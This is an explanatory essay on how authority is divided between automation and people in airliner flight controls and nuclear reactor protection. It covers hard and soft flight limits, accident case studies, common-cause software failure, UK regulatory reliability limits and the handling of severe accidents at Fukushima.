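Aircraft designers have disagreed on whether the pilot or the computer should prevail. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has built airliners whose computers enforce hard limits in "normal law", the control mode used when the sensors and computers are working properly. A pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets as much lift as the aircraft can safely produce, but cannot stall it. With the flaps up, the pilot also cannot exceed 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) or bank beyond 67 degrees.

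Boeing chose soft limits for its computer-controlled airliners, starting with the 777. If the pilot banks a 777 beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a smaller angle, but the pilot can override it by pushing hard enough. The designers wanted to warn pilots and leave them the final decision.

A hard limit helps in an emergency because a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. A soft limit gives the pilot more freedom to respond to situations the designers did not foresee, but it also makes it easier for a panicked pilot to lose control.

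Advocates of soft limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, while the crew concentrated on the engine. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. Everyone survived, and the crew recovered at around 10,000 feet after manoeuvres that reached about 5 g and tore parts off the tail.

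If the recovery path is approximated as part of a circle, an aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres a second needs about 1,240 metres of height to level out at 2.5 g, and about 470 metres at 5 g. With only 1,000 metres left, it could recover at 5 g but would crash under a hard limit of 2.5 g.

The case against hard limits is weaker than it first appears, because another aircraft might have broken up at 5 g. Designers normally have to show only that an airliner can survive one and a half times its limit load, or 3.75 g for a limit of 2.5 g. Hard limits might also have prevented the extreme roll that made such a recovery necessary. The more general lesson is that automatic control can hide a growing problem from operators, as the autopilot did here and as a level controller can do with a leak.

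Qantas Flight 72 shows what can happen when a hard limit acts on false data. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send false values for the angle at which the wing met the air. The flight control computers compared the three units and filtered out brief spikes, but they could accept a second spike that came 1.2 seconds after the first. They responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down sharply, then did so again a few minutes later. The captain pulled back on the stick, which at first had no effect. The first dive threw people against the ceiling, and at least 119 of the 315 on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Having three units did not prevent the false action because a flaw in the common software let bad data from one of them through.

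The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when one sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents that sensor was wrong. The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds after they released them. In the first accident the captain countered it more than 20 times. The pilots could also cut off power to the tail motor. In the second accident they did, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They restored the power and MCAS acted again.

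These accidents show that the power to override may be of little use in practice. Amid several warnings, the pilots had to recognise MCAS, a function their manuals had not described, and disable it before the aircraft went too fast. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, keeps MCAS inactive if they disagree, and lets it act only once for each high reading. It also limits MCAS so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. The accidents are not evidence about Boeing's soft limits, because the 737 MAX has largely conventional controls and MCAS was not a limit of that kind.

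### Why the answers differ

The table comparing the rules splits nuclear protection into two columns because the ban on overriding a shutdown is nearly absolute, while the rules for cooling and injection allow exceptions.

| | Reactor shutdown | Emergency cooling and injection | Airbus hard limits | Boeing soft limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people start the protective action? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by flying away from the limit | Yes, by flying away from the limit |
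| Can people stop it or exceed the limit? | No | Only in strictly defined conditions | Not in normal law | Yes, with more force |
| Who resets it? | Operators, deliberately | Operators, deliberately | It ends when the aircraft is back within limits | It ends when the aircraft is back within limits |
| What happens after a serious equipment failure? | The reactor shuts down | Equipment goes to a preset state, often as it was | The computers drop some or all limits | The computers drop some or all limits |
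| Is there a known safe state? | Yes, if cooling continues | Partly | Not in flight | Not in flight |
| What can a false action cause? | Lost production and a need for cooling | Overcooling, overfilling or loss of coolant | Injury or loss of control | Heavy controls, which the pilot can overcome |

A known safe state is the best reason for giving automation final authority. When a reactor protection system loses reliable sensor data, it can insert the control rods, and people can investigate the fault afterwards. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so its computers return more control to the pilots when they lose reliable data. Emergency injection is an intermediate case, because both running the pumps and stopping them can eventually do harm. This is why ONR's rules are less absolute for cooling than for shutdown.

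A fast fault leaves no time for anyone to approve a correct automatic action, which favours automation, but it also leaves no time to diagnose a false one, which counts against it. A control room crew facing unnecessary injection may have 20 minutes to compare instruments, whereas the Qantas captain had about a second before people hit the ceiling. A pilot's override therefore has to work through a movement the pilot would make anyway, such as pulling on the controls. A plant can require keys, checks and a second opinion before operators override an automatic action.

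Good sensing can justify giving automation more authority, but the number of sensors is a poor measure of how good the sensing is. A plant can have four separate channels for water level and check them against temperature or flow. No nuclear protection system of comparable importance would be allowed to act on a single sensor, as MCAS did. The A330 had three sensors, but a common filter made them less independent than they appeared.

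The more harm a false action can do, the better the sensing has to be. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive and places a demand on the cooling systems, but the plant is designed to survive it. Pushing an airliner's nose down by mistake can injure people at cruising height and, near the ground, kill everyone on board. Before designers prevent people from stopping an automatic action, they should show that the plant or aircraft could withstand a false one for as long as the lock would last. Injection into a reactor with 20 minutes of spare volume can pass that test if the crew can unlock the controls in time. The protection that pushed down the nose of the Qantas aircraft could not have passed it with any lock long enough for the crew to notice.

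## Backing up computer-based protection

If operators are not allowed to interfere with automatic protection, the plant depends on that protection working. In new reactors, a computer usually triggers it, and computers can fail in a way that adding sensors and processors does not prevent.

### Why identical computers fail together

Hardware mostly fails at random, so redundancy works well. An amplifier may burn out this week while the identical one beside it lasts another ten years. In the earlier comparison of voting arrangements, four level channels that each failed to detect low water once in 100 demands together missed only four demands in a million.

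Software does not wear out, but it fails when particular inputs and stored values lead the computer to a mistake already in the program, as ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, explains. Four identical computers that monitor the same steam generator receive nearly the same inputs, so they are likely to fail together. This is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate systems at once.

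Programmers might guard against faulty sensors by making each channel ignore any water level that falls faster than a set rate. If a pipe then breaks and the level falls that fast, all four channels will reject true readings and the auxiliary feedwater pumps will stay off. A fifth channel with the same rule would not help. If one demand in 10,000 exposes a mistake of this kind, the four-channel system fails on about 104 demands in a million instead of four.

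The first Ariane 5 rocket failed on 4 June 1996 because the same software fault shut down both its navigation unit and the identical backup. The software came from the slower Ariane 4 and tried to store a number too large for the space allowed. The two units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

ONR states in draft principle EDS.5 that the possibility of common-cause failure limits a system's overall reliability, however many redundant channels it has. A claim of high reliability is credible only with measures such as segregation (keeping equipment apart) and diversity (performing the same function by different means).

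### The limit on one computer

ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best reliability that a dutyholder can justify for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques. It would consider a better figure if software engineering improved enough to support one. The acceptable claim depends on the system's safety class if the dutyholder has a robust justification. Otherwise, the dutyholder should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands.

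| Safety class | Failures on demand that ONR initially accepts | Best claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The justification has two parts. The dutyholder shows that the supplier followed good practice from specification to commissioning, and people independent of the supplier then examine the finished product. If they find many errors, the dutyholder has to correct them and also go back through the production process to find out whether similar errors remain.

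Testing shows why the limit is hard to improve. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, it will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99 per cent confident that *p* is no worse than one in 10,000, engineers need enough tests to bring this probability down to 1 per cent:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.01, so *n* ≈ 46,000

Accepting 50 per cent confidence, as analysts may when estimating a plant's overall risk, reduces the number of tests from 46,000 to about 7,000. At ten minutes a test, 46,000 tests would take 320 days, and demonstrating a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take nearly nine years. If the system fails a test, engineers have to correct it and test the revised version.

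The tests must also resemble the demands the plant will place on the system, in roughly the same proportions. If nobody expected a level to fall as fast as it did in the pipe-break example, the system could pass all 46,000 tests and still contain the mistake.

Draft principle EDS.21 would replace the current principle on computer-based safety systems. It calls for recognised standards, quality management and independent assessment, with more assessment for more demanding claims. ONR adds that where a dutyholder cannot demonstrate the reliability of one system, using diverse systems, such as ones based on different technologies, can reduce the reliability target for each. EDS.21 gives no numerical limit and does not mention statistical testing, which the 2014 text highly recommends, so inspectors would still need the guide for both.

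### What a backup adds

The table below shows the effect of different backups if the plant needs protection once a year. The main system fails once in 10,000 demands, the automatic backup once in 1,000 and the operator once in ten. All the figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Unprotected demands a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| With an independent automatic backup | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
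| With the same backup and a shared failure of 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With an independent operator as the backup | 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ |

An independent backup does not have to be as reliable as the main system. One that is ten times as likely to fail still cuts the frequency of unprotected demands by a factor of 1,000, to once in ten million years.

A shared failure with a probability of one in a million makes it eleven times as likely that both systems fail, raising the probability from 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Improving the backup tenfold would then lower it only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. The designers would do better to look for what the two systems share, such as a level sensor, a power supply or a technician who calibrates both.

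Operator backup reduces the frequency tenfold, which is worthwhile, but the frequency is still 100 times higher than with the independent automatic backup. Only the automatic backup brings it close to or below ONR's draft regulatory focus level for the largest off-site doses. The operator must also be independent of the computer. If the failed computer also supplies the operator's displays, and the operator then misses nine demands in ten, the frequency is 9 × 10⁻⁵, hardly better than with no backup.

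Using two different computers may not make their failures independent. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, and a mistake in the specification can end up in every version.

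ONR considers it "an open question" whether anyone can demonstrate that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough for their failure probabilities to be multiplied. Where protection has to be better than one failure in 10,000 and a large release is possible, ONR currently expects a simple hardware-based system as the second line. It may accept two diverse computers as a special case, with a full examination of the scientific evidence, an independent assessment and an analysis of everything that could make both fail.

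### Sizewell B

Sizewell B in Suffolk, Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor, set the British precedent for backing up computer-based protection. In 1989 an MP asked the government about relying solely on computers for the reactor's safety. The minister replied that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, alongside a secondary system that was not computerised (Hansard, 1989). Hansard's *Sizewell B* also records that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

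The secondary system uses Laddics, magnetic devices that perform logic without a program. For the most frequent faults, the operator claimed that the two systems together would fail once in ten million demands. Sources differ on how much each system contributes. ONR gives typical figures of one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer and one in 10,000 for the hardware. *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, from the Health and Safety Executive, which then included the nuclear inspectorate, gives one in 10,000 for the computer alone. Both figures for the computer can be correct if the operator claimed lower reliability for it in combination with the hardware than by itself.

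Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, report that the rates analysts had assigned to common-cause failures, rather than random failures, limited the reliability claimed for both systems. Extra channels would therefore have done little to raise the claimed reliability.

### The UK EPR

EDF and AREVA proposed a different arrangement for the UK EPR, the French design that EDF is building at Hinkley Point C. Two computer platforms provided the protection, and HSE noted that the same company had originally developed both. EDF and AREVA claimed that the platforms together would fail once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than Sizewell B's protection. As far as HSE knew, the developers of the second platform had not followed nuclear standards for protection systems.

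HSE also objected that less important systems could send signals to the main protection system, so a fault in one of them might have interfered with a reactor shutdown. British practice normally allows signals between these systems to travel only outwards from the protection system.

When the companies tested more modest reliability claims, the plant's estimated risk rose close to or above HSE's basic safety levels. In April 2009 HSE raised a formal regulatory issue and suggested a hardware backup, pointing out that the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland had one. This was good evidence that a backup was reasonably practicable. ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) records the revised claims.

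| System | Original failure claim | Revised failure claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system (computer) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Second platform (computer) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised safety system | Not in the design | 10⁻³ |
| All multiplied together | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The product is the same, but it depends less on the two computers being independent. If one error disabled both computers once in 10,000 demands, the original design would also fail once in 10,000 demands, while the revised design would fail once in ten million, the same as Sizewell B. The product of all three figures still assumes complete independence, and ONR asked the companies to justify their claims in combination as well as separately.

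It also asked about parts shared by more than one line of protection, including sensors and the modules that pass commands to pumps and valves. These modules have to select which command takes priority, for example when a failed computer signals a pump to stop and the backup signals it to start. If the module fails, the pump may receive neither command.

### The AP1000 and a newer design

The AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor, has a computer-based main protection system and a separate backup called the diverse actuation system. Westinghouse first proposed to build the backup from field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers configure by writing code. These chips need not run a program as an ordinary computer does, but ONR treats them like software because their complexity and design process are similar. ONR's *Diversity of PLS, PMS (inc CIM) and DAS* identified an apparent lack of diversity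 between the backup and part of the main system.

Westinghouse changed the backup to non-programmable electronics. ONR records that it also changed the voting. The original design required both of two channels to agree before the backup acted, which was the least reliable arrangement in the earlier comparison. The new design requires two out of three channels to agree, or uses a dual arrangement in which either channel of a pair can trigger the backup. ONR also wanted assurance that the backup would stay in service while the reactor was running.

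Rolls-Royce SMR has reversed the usual ranking of protection systems in its small reactor. The hardwired diverse protection system is in Class 1, while the main reactor protection system is in Class 2. This places the heaviest demand on the system whose reliability is easiest to show. ONR sees strong potential for independence in this arrangement, but notes that a target of one failure in 1,000 for the Class 2 systems will need stronger evidence than that class normally requires.

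### Automatic or manual backup

A crew can serve as the backup only if it has enough time to act. It has enough time to refill the storage tank, but normally not to start auxiliary feedwater.

Analysts may find that the crew has more time to act if the analysis uses best estimates instead of cautious ones. Best estimates are reasonable here because a software failure rarely coincides with another fault. Suppose a best estimate gives the crew 20 minutes to start the pumps. An alarm independent of the computer sounds after two minutes, the crew takes six minutes to understand the problem, and starting the pumps by hand takes one more minute, so the crew finishes at nine minutes. Without the alarm, the first sign might be a rising coolant temperature at 12 minutes, and the crew would finish at 19.

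Detecting a computer failure can be harder than responding to it. If the computer stops, a simple timer can sound an alarm when its regular signal fails to arrive. If it keeps running but produces the wrong result, as in the pipe-break example, its own checks may not detect the error. ONR tells inspectors to reject any claim that a system's diagnostics detect every fault. A separate circuit could sound an alarm if the water is low and there is no pump flow. It would need its own sensors, since a screen frozen on the last normal reading is more misleading than a blank one.

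Backup manual controls need a route to the equipment that bypasses the protection computer. A start button that sends its request through a failed computer will do nothing, so its wiring has to join the circuit downstream of the computer. ONR found that the original UK EPR design had no Class 1 displays or manual controls in the main control room or the remote shutdown station. The companies behind the design agreed to add them, including a panel with push buttons, indicator lights and analogue displays. ONR also asked why the panel's controls could not stay live in normal operation, since the crew would otherwise have to activate the panel before using it.

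A manual backup needs less equipment, but ONR warns that a dutyholder who relies on people to perform to a high standard has to show that they will keep doing so throughout the plant's life.

### The American approach

In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy on common-cause failure in digital systems after its staff raised the subject in the paper SECY-93-087. The policy treated such failures as beyond the design basis but still required applicants to analyse them. In May 2023 the NRC expanded the policy to allow risk-based arguments.

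| | 1993 policy | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Combine the digital failure with each event in the accident analysis, using best-estimate methods | Use best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach or both |
| If the failure could disable a safety function | Provide a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that protects the plant | Provide a diverse means, justify other measures, or show that the failure is not significant to risk |
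| Main control room | Provide independent, diverse displays and controls for critical safety functions | Do the same, or propose an alternative with a commensurate level of safety |

The NRC revised its review guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19, in 2024 to reflect the change. Under both policies, the diverse means can be manual if the crew has time to act, and it doesn't have to meet the full standard for safety equipment if its quality is good enough. Neither policy sets a numerical limit for software, as ONR does, or a general expectation that the backup will be simple hardware.

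The two countries also use 30 minutes differently. ONR generally allows operators 30 minutes to think before a safety case can rely on their action. An earlier version of the American guidance called for closer review when the time available exceeded the time the crew needed by less than 30 minutes. The crew that finished in nine of the 20 minutes available would have a margin of 11 minutes, so it could have passed the American review with good evidence but would not have met the British rule.

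Risk-based arguments make sense for rare events. If an event occurs once in ten million years, even software that always failed would leave only 10⁻⁷ unprotected events a year, and a dedicated backup would achieve little. The argument is weaker if it depends on a very low probability of software failure, because nobody can measure that probability well. Applicants can avoid relying on it by assuming that the software fails and checking whether the risk is still acceptable.

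### Can a backup make the plant less safe?

One objection to backups is that, like other automation, they need testing and repair and sometimes actuate spuriously. This objection is strongest when the fault a backup guards against is rare. Suppose a backup actuates spuriously once in ten years, and one in 10,000 of these actuations leads to a serious accident. The backup then adds 10⁻⁵ serious accidents a year.

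For a fault that occurs once a year, the automatic backup in the earlier table prevents almost 10⁻⁴ unprotected demands a year, about ten times the harm added by its false starts. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 years, it prevents only 10⁻⁷ a year, and the false starts do 100 times more harm than that. A backup should therefore concentrate on frequent faults, as the combined claim at Sizewell B did, instead of copying every function of the main system.

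Designers can also choose which functions to leave manual. In Westinghouse's standard AP1000 design, the diverse actuation system can start cooling automatically, but it opens the valves that depressurise the reactor circuit only when an operator commands it. Opening those valves by mistake would release coolant into the containment. To avoid unnecessary starts, designers can set the backup to act slightly later than the main system. For example, if the main system acts at a water level of 25 per cent and the safety analysis assumes a start by 20 per cent, the backup could act at 22 per cent.

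How much complexity a backup adds depends on what it connects to. The UK EPR gained a backup system, but its designers also removed most incoming network connections from the main protection system, so a fault elsewhere had fewer ways to reach it. Hardwired equipment may need parts that few manufacturers still make, but computers also age. In 2011 ONR warned that the UK EPR's second computer platform might be obsolete before it could be installed in Britain.

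## Leaving severe accidents to human judgement

If the main protection, its backup and every other means of cooling fail, the plant is outside the conditions for which its designers wrote automatic rules. Such a rule triggers an action when a measurement reaches a set value, such as starting the pumps when the water level falls to 25 per cent. In a severe accident, the measurement may be wrong and the action may do as much harm as good.

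Once fuel melts and moves, its behaviour no longer matches the assumptions built into the plant's control systems. Gauges may lose power or fail in the heat. Water poured onto very hot fuel cools it, but the steam reacts with the metal cladding and produces hydrogen, which can explode. The IAEA concluded in 1992 that an operator's flexibility is "indispensable" when knowledge of the plant is this uncertain. Capability lists also include this ability to improvise among human strengths.

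ONR notes in the 2026 draft that many sequences of failures tend to converge on a limited set of accident states, and that designers aim their measures at those states. For example, a containment filling with hydrogen needs much the same treatment whether a flood or a broken pipe started the accident. Designers can therefore prepare equipment for accidents they have not foreseen in detail, which weakens the common argument that automation cannot handle severe accidents because no designer can list every sequence. However, designers still cannot know what will be working when the plant needs it.

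The IAEA doubted that operators would recognise patterns consistently in adverse conditions. But it said their performance often declines gradually under stress, which gives them a chance to seek help or change strategy, whereas a simple device may stop working suddenly.

### What ONR expects of people

The 30-minute expectation does not apply to claims for early action to mitigate a severe accident. ONR also accepts best estimates of how long such actions take. If a crew needs 15 minutes to start a containment spray and has 25 minutes available, the safety case may be able to rely on that action, which it could not do for a design basis fault.

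The estimate still has to allow for the conditions. If darkness and protective clothing double the time to 30 minutes, the crew will be too late. ONR points out that operators' direct experience of such events comes only from exercises and perhaps from simulators with limited models. It therefore wants inspectors to treat claims for early action with "considerable caution". A dutyholder that cannot substantiate a claim should change the design or the way it operates the plant.

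Best estimates can be safer than cautious assumptions. ONR's *Severe Accident Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors, warns that a cautious assumption in one area can produce an unsafe result in another. For example, if analysts overestimate how fast containment pressure rises, a crew may release radioactive gas that it could have kept inside.

ONR still prefers passive and automatic measures, but it judges each scenario on its merits, giving most weight to how fast the accident develops. An accidental chain reaction in a fuel plant happens too suddenly for anyone to respond, so shielding has to protect the workers. If an accident takes many hours to escalate, people may have time to bring a mobile pump. ONR expects permanent connection points that people can reach in accident conditions, and regular exercises to show that they can connect the pump in time.

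ONR also warns that human error can defeat several levels of defence at once. A crew that misread a water level early in the fault may still believe its first diagnosis when the fuel begins to melt, which is one reason to bring in other people.

### From procedures to guidelines

Operators follow emergency operating procedures, which prescribe each step, until fuel damage is imminent. They then switch to severe accident management guidelines, which offer a range of actions. Analysts choose the switching point in advance. In a pressurised water reactor, it might be a certain core outlet temperature combined with high radiation in the containment.

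In the IAEA's 2019 guide on accident management, the first priority also changes from preventing fuel damage to keeping the containment intact once significant fuel damage has occurred. The IAEA says the guidelines should prescribe an action only where nobody doubts its benefit. For other actions, they should describe the possible good and bad effects, with figures where available. The table gives typical examples.

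| Action | Benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inject water onto hot fuel | Cools the fuel | Produces steam and hydrogen |
| Lower the reactor pressure | Lets low-pressure pumps inject water | Loses coolant and may stop steam-driven pumps |
| Spray water into the containment | Condenses steam and lowers pressure | Can make a steam and hydrogen mixture flammable |
| Vent the containment | Lowers pressure | Releases radioactive material |

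The IAEA suggests using simple calculations or graphs drawn in advance if gauges fail. For example, a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts still produces about 30 megawatts when decay heat has fallen to one per cent of full power. This boils away roughly 48 tonnes of water an hour, so a crew without a level gauge knows how much water it has to replace.

Authority usually moves too. The shift supervisor in the control room directs the response under the procedures, but under the guidelines many plants give decisions on strategy to an emergency director, who is advised by engineers in a technical support centre. The control room staff then carry out those decisions. The engineers bring more expertise and a fresh view, but they depend on whatever information about the plant reaches their room. They also need time to assemble, so at some plants the control room continues with the procedures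 in the meantime. Training material from the IAEA (2024) lists the transfer of responsibility and the qualifications of the decision-maker among the Fukushima lessons that shaped the 2019 guide.

Suppose the support team has to decide whether to vent the containment now or wait three hours for an evacuation. There are 10,000 people nearby now, and 1,000 will remain in three hours. Venting would give each person present 2 mSv, while a ruptured containment would give each person 200 mSv. Multiplying people by dose, venting now costs 20,000 person-mSv and venting later costs 2,000. But the containment may rupture during the wait, with probability *p*, when about 5,000 people are still there. Waiting is better if:

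1,000,000*p* + 2,000(1 − *p*) < 20,000, so *p* < 1.8 per cent

Software could do this calculation instantly, and a guideline could include the precalculated result. The difficulty is judging, from a pressure gauge that may be wrong, whether the chance of rupture is one per cent or five. Human judgement is valuable here only if the team has information about the plant that the software lacks.

### Fukushima Daiichi

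On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site, and Unit 1 lost its generators and batteries.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside a tank of water, condenses and flows back by gravity. The condensers need no pumps, but valves in the pipes must be open. Both condensers started automatically after the earthquake. Operators closed them 11 minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed, then opened and closed one repeatedly to control the pressure. That condenser was closed when the tsunami struck.

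The loss of battery power also triggered the circuit that detected broken condenser pipes, which signalled the isolation valves to close as if a pipe had broken. This would have been the right response to a break, but here it helped cut off the reactor's remaining cooling. The indicator lights had gone out, so the operators could not see the valve positions.

Some indicator lights came back at about 18:18 and showed that condenser valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. Fearing that the tank had run dry, they closed one again seven minutes later. Staff at the site's emergency centre still believed that the condensers were working. A little steam had earlier been seen coming from the building and taken as a good sign, and nobody on the shift had ever used the condensers in earnest. That evening, a gauge that had come back on falsely showed water above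 the fuel, because heat had boiled away water in its reference pipe. Towards midnight, a containment pressure reading came in far too high, and the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, finally concluded that cooling had probably failed. Later analyses put the start of melting several hours earlier.

Yoshida ordered preparations for venting just after midnight. The valves needed electricity and compressed air, which the plant no longer had. Workers studied drawings by torchlight and waited for confirmation that people nearby had left. In the morning one team opened a valve by hand, but radiation forced the next team back. Others found a portable compressor, and the pressure fell at about 14:30, more than 14 hours after the order. An hour later, hydrogen exploded in the reactor building. Most of the delay came after the decision, so a quicker decision by Yoshida alone would not have prevented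 it. Recognising earlier that the condensers had stopped would have given the teams several more hours to work, with less radiation.

By then the crew was running out of fresh water for Unit 1. That evening, workers began injecting seawater, which would ruin the reactor for future use. A senior company representative at the prime minister's office told Yoshida to stop because the government had not yet agreed. Yoshida quietly told his staff to continue, then announced over the video link that injection would stop.

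The superintendent was right to keep injecting water, since the fuel needed it and the objections did not justify an interruption. His decision probably prevented less damage than people first thought, because much of the core had already melted and some of the water flowed into other pipes. A designer also cannot rely on a good superintendent disobeying a bad order. The plant needed a clear rule giving the person on site authority to keep cooling the reactor.

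Leaving decisions to the local operators went badly at Unit 3. Early on 13 March, they stopped a steam-driven injection pump because they feared its turbine would break. They planned to use a fire pump instead, but could not open the relief valves to lower the reactor pressure. The emergency centre learned of this about an hour later, and the reactor went without water for nearly seven hours.

### Fukushima Daini

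The same tsunami hit Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 12 kilometres to the south. Three of its reactors lost the seawater pumps that carried away their heat. Operators kept the cores covered with water, but heat built up in the containments.

The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, sent teams to inspect the damage, then ordered replacement motors and cable. In little more than a day, about 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to link the damaged pumps to buildings that still had power. When pressure began to rise fastest in Unit 1, Masuda changed the plan and had them connect its pumps first. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March, without fuel damage.

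The designers had not specified this cable route, and no automatic system could have laid the cable. But Daini, unlike Daiichi, still had one working power line from the grid. This kept the lights and gauges on in its control rooms, so Masuda could see which reactor was in most danger. It would therefore be unfair to attribute the different outcomes to better judgement at Daini.

At both plants, people were good at finding new ways to perform a function once they knew what the reactor needed. At Daiichi, workers used fire engines as injection pumps and car batteries to power gauges and open relief valves. Their worst mistakes were about what other teams had done and, when readings were missing or false, about the state of the reactors. Two plants are a small sample, but they suggest that a designer who leaves severe accidents to people should first protect the instruments, their power supply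 and the means of communication. In the draft, ONR expects dutyholders to provide suitable instruments for accident conditions and to test the guidelines in exercises.

### Taking decisions away from people

Another response to Daiichi is to give exhausted people fewer decisions to make. AREVA NP & EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for the UK EPR, describes a reactor with several passive features for handling a core melt.

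If molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel, it collects in a pit lined with sacrificial concrete. The melt takes time to penetrate the concrete, so it gathers in one place before spreading into a core catcher, a wide compartment where it forms a thin layer that is easier to cool. The arriving melt triggers valves that let water flow into the compartment by gravity. Nobody has to decide when to flood it, which matters because water in the pit at the wrong moment could cause a steam explosion.

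Hydrogen control works in a similar way. Foils burst or open at set pressures and temperatures so that gases mix throughout the containment, and dampers open if they lose power. The reactor has 47 recombiners, which use a catalyst to combine hydrogen with oxygen to form water. The designers chose this number to bring the average hydrogen concentration below 4 per cent, the limit for burning, within the first 12 hours.

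The containment also needs no active heat removal during those 12 hours. AREVA NP & EDF saw no need for a venting system, because the core catcher limits the gas that forms when the molten core reacts with concrete. Operators therefore do not have to decide whether to vent, a decision that took a long time to carry out at Daiichi.

These features are a strong reason to depend less on people, but they do not eliminate that dependence. The isolation condensers at Unit 1 were passive too, but closed valves stopped them from working. Passive equipment can also have competing effects. For example, the EPR's designers had to study whether recombiners would make radioactive iodine more volatile. If an accident differs from the one the designers assumed, an operator may be unable to adjust a passive feature.

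The table shows how the EPR divides the main functions. The reasons are inferences from the design.

| Function | Who or what performs it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mix gases and remove hydrogen | Passive equipment | It must work everywhere at once, without power |
| Catch and flood molten fuel | Passive equipment | Nobody could reach it, and timing is critical |
| Lower the reactor pressure | Operator, when the core outlet reaches 650 °C | A false opening would release coolant |
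| Remove heat after 12 hours | Pumped cooling, with staff to keep it available | There is time to restore power and make repairs |
| Connect mobile equipment and set priorities | People | The right choice depends on the damage |

Lowering the pressure is a surprising action to leave to an operator, because it has a clear trigger and the IAEA uses it as its example of an action beneficial enough to prescribe. The best argument for doing so, as with feed and bleed, is that the plant should need it so rarely that false openings by an automatic system could do more harm than the system prevented. The operator's main job is to confirm that the signal is real, which takes less judgement than choosing a strategy but still requires a temperature reading the operator can trust.

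## Recording, testing and judging the allocation

ONR expects the dutyholder to document each allocation, with the reasons for it and the criteria that contributed to it, in case someone has to revisit it. For example, an engineer who wants to motorise a manual valve twenty years after a plant opens needs to know why the designers left it manual.

### A completed record

The record should also cover the options the team rejected, the trade-offs it made, and the supporting tasks that automation creates for people. It needs links to the fault schedule and the human reliability analysis. The example below uses illustrative figures and covers starting the backup water supply after a loss of main feedwater.

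| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Function | Start a backup water supply when the steam generators run low |
| Decision | Automatic throughout: the pumps start when two of four channels read below 25 per cent |
| Deciding criterion | Speed, because the pumps must start within one minute |
| Rejected option: manual start | A crew would succeed within the minute only 80 per cent of the time |
| Rejected option: tank that drains by gravity | Water could not enter the steam generators until someone or something lowered their pressure |
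| Backup | A hardwired system starts the same pumps at 22 per cent, and operators have a separate manual start |
| New tasks for people | Calibrate the level channels; test the pumps monthly and reopen the valves afterwards; check that water arrives; reset the system |
| Fault schedule | Loss of main feedwater, once in five years |
| Reliability claims | The main system fails once in 10,000 demands and the hardwired backup once in 1,000; no claim on operators in the first 30 minutes |
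| Human errors to analyse | Miscalibrating every channel; leaving valves closed after a test |
| Reasons to reopen the decision | A change to the pumps, the start level or the test interval |

The pumps start without any action by control room operators, but whether they deliver water depends on the technician who tests them. Suppose one test in 1,000 ends with a shared valve closed, and nobody notices until the next test. The pumps will then deliver no water on about one demand in 1,000, ten times as often as the main protection system fails to start them. The hardwired backup starts the same pumps, so it would not help, and a record that covered only the start signal would leave out most of the risk.

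Hitachi-GE reviewed operating experience for the UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor it proposed for Britain. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Human Factors* (2018) reports that most of the human errors the review found at American and European plants occurred in maintenance and testing.

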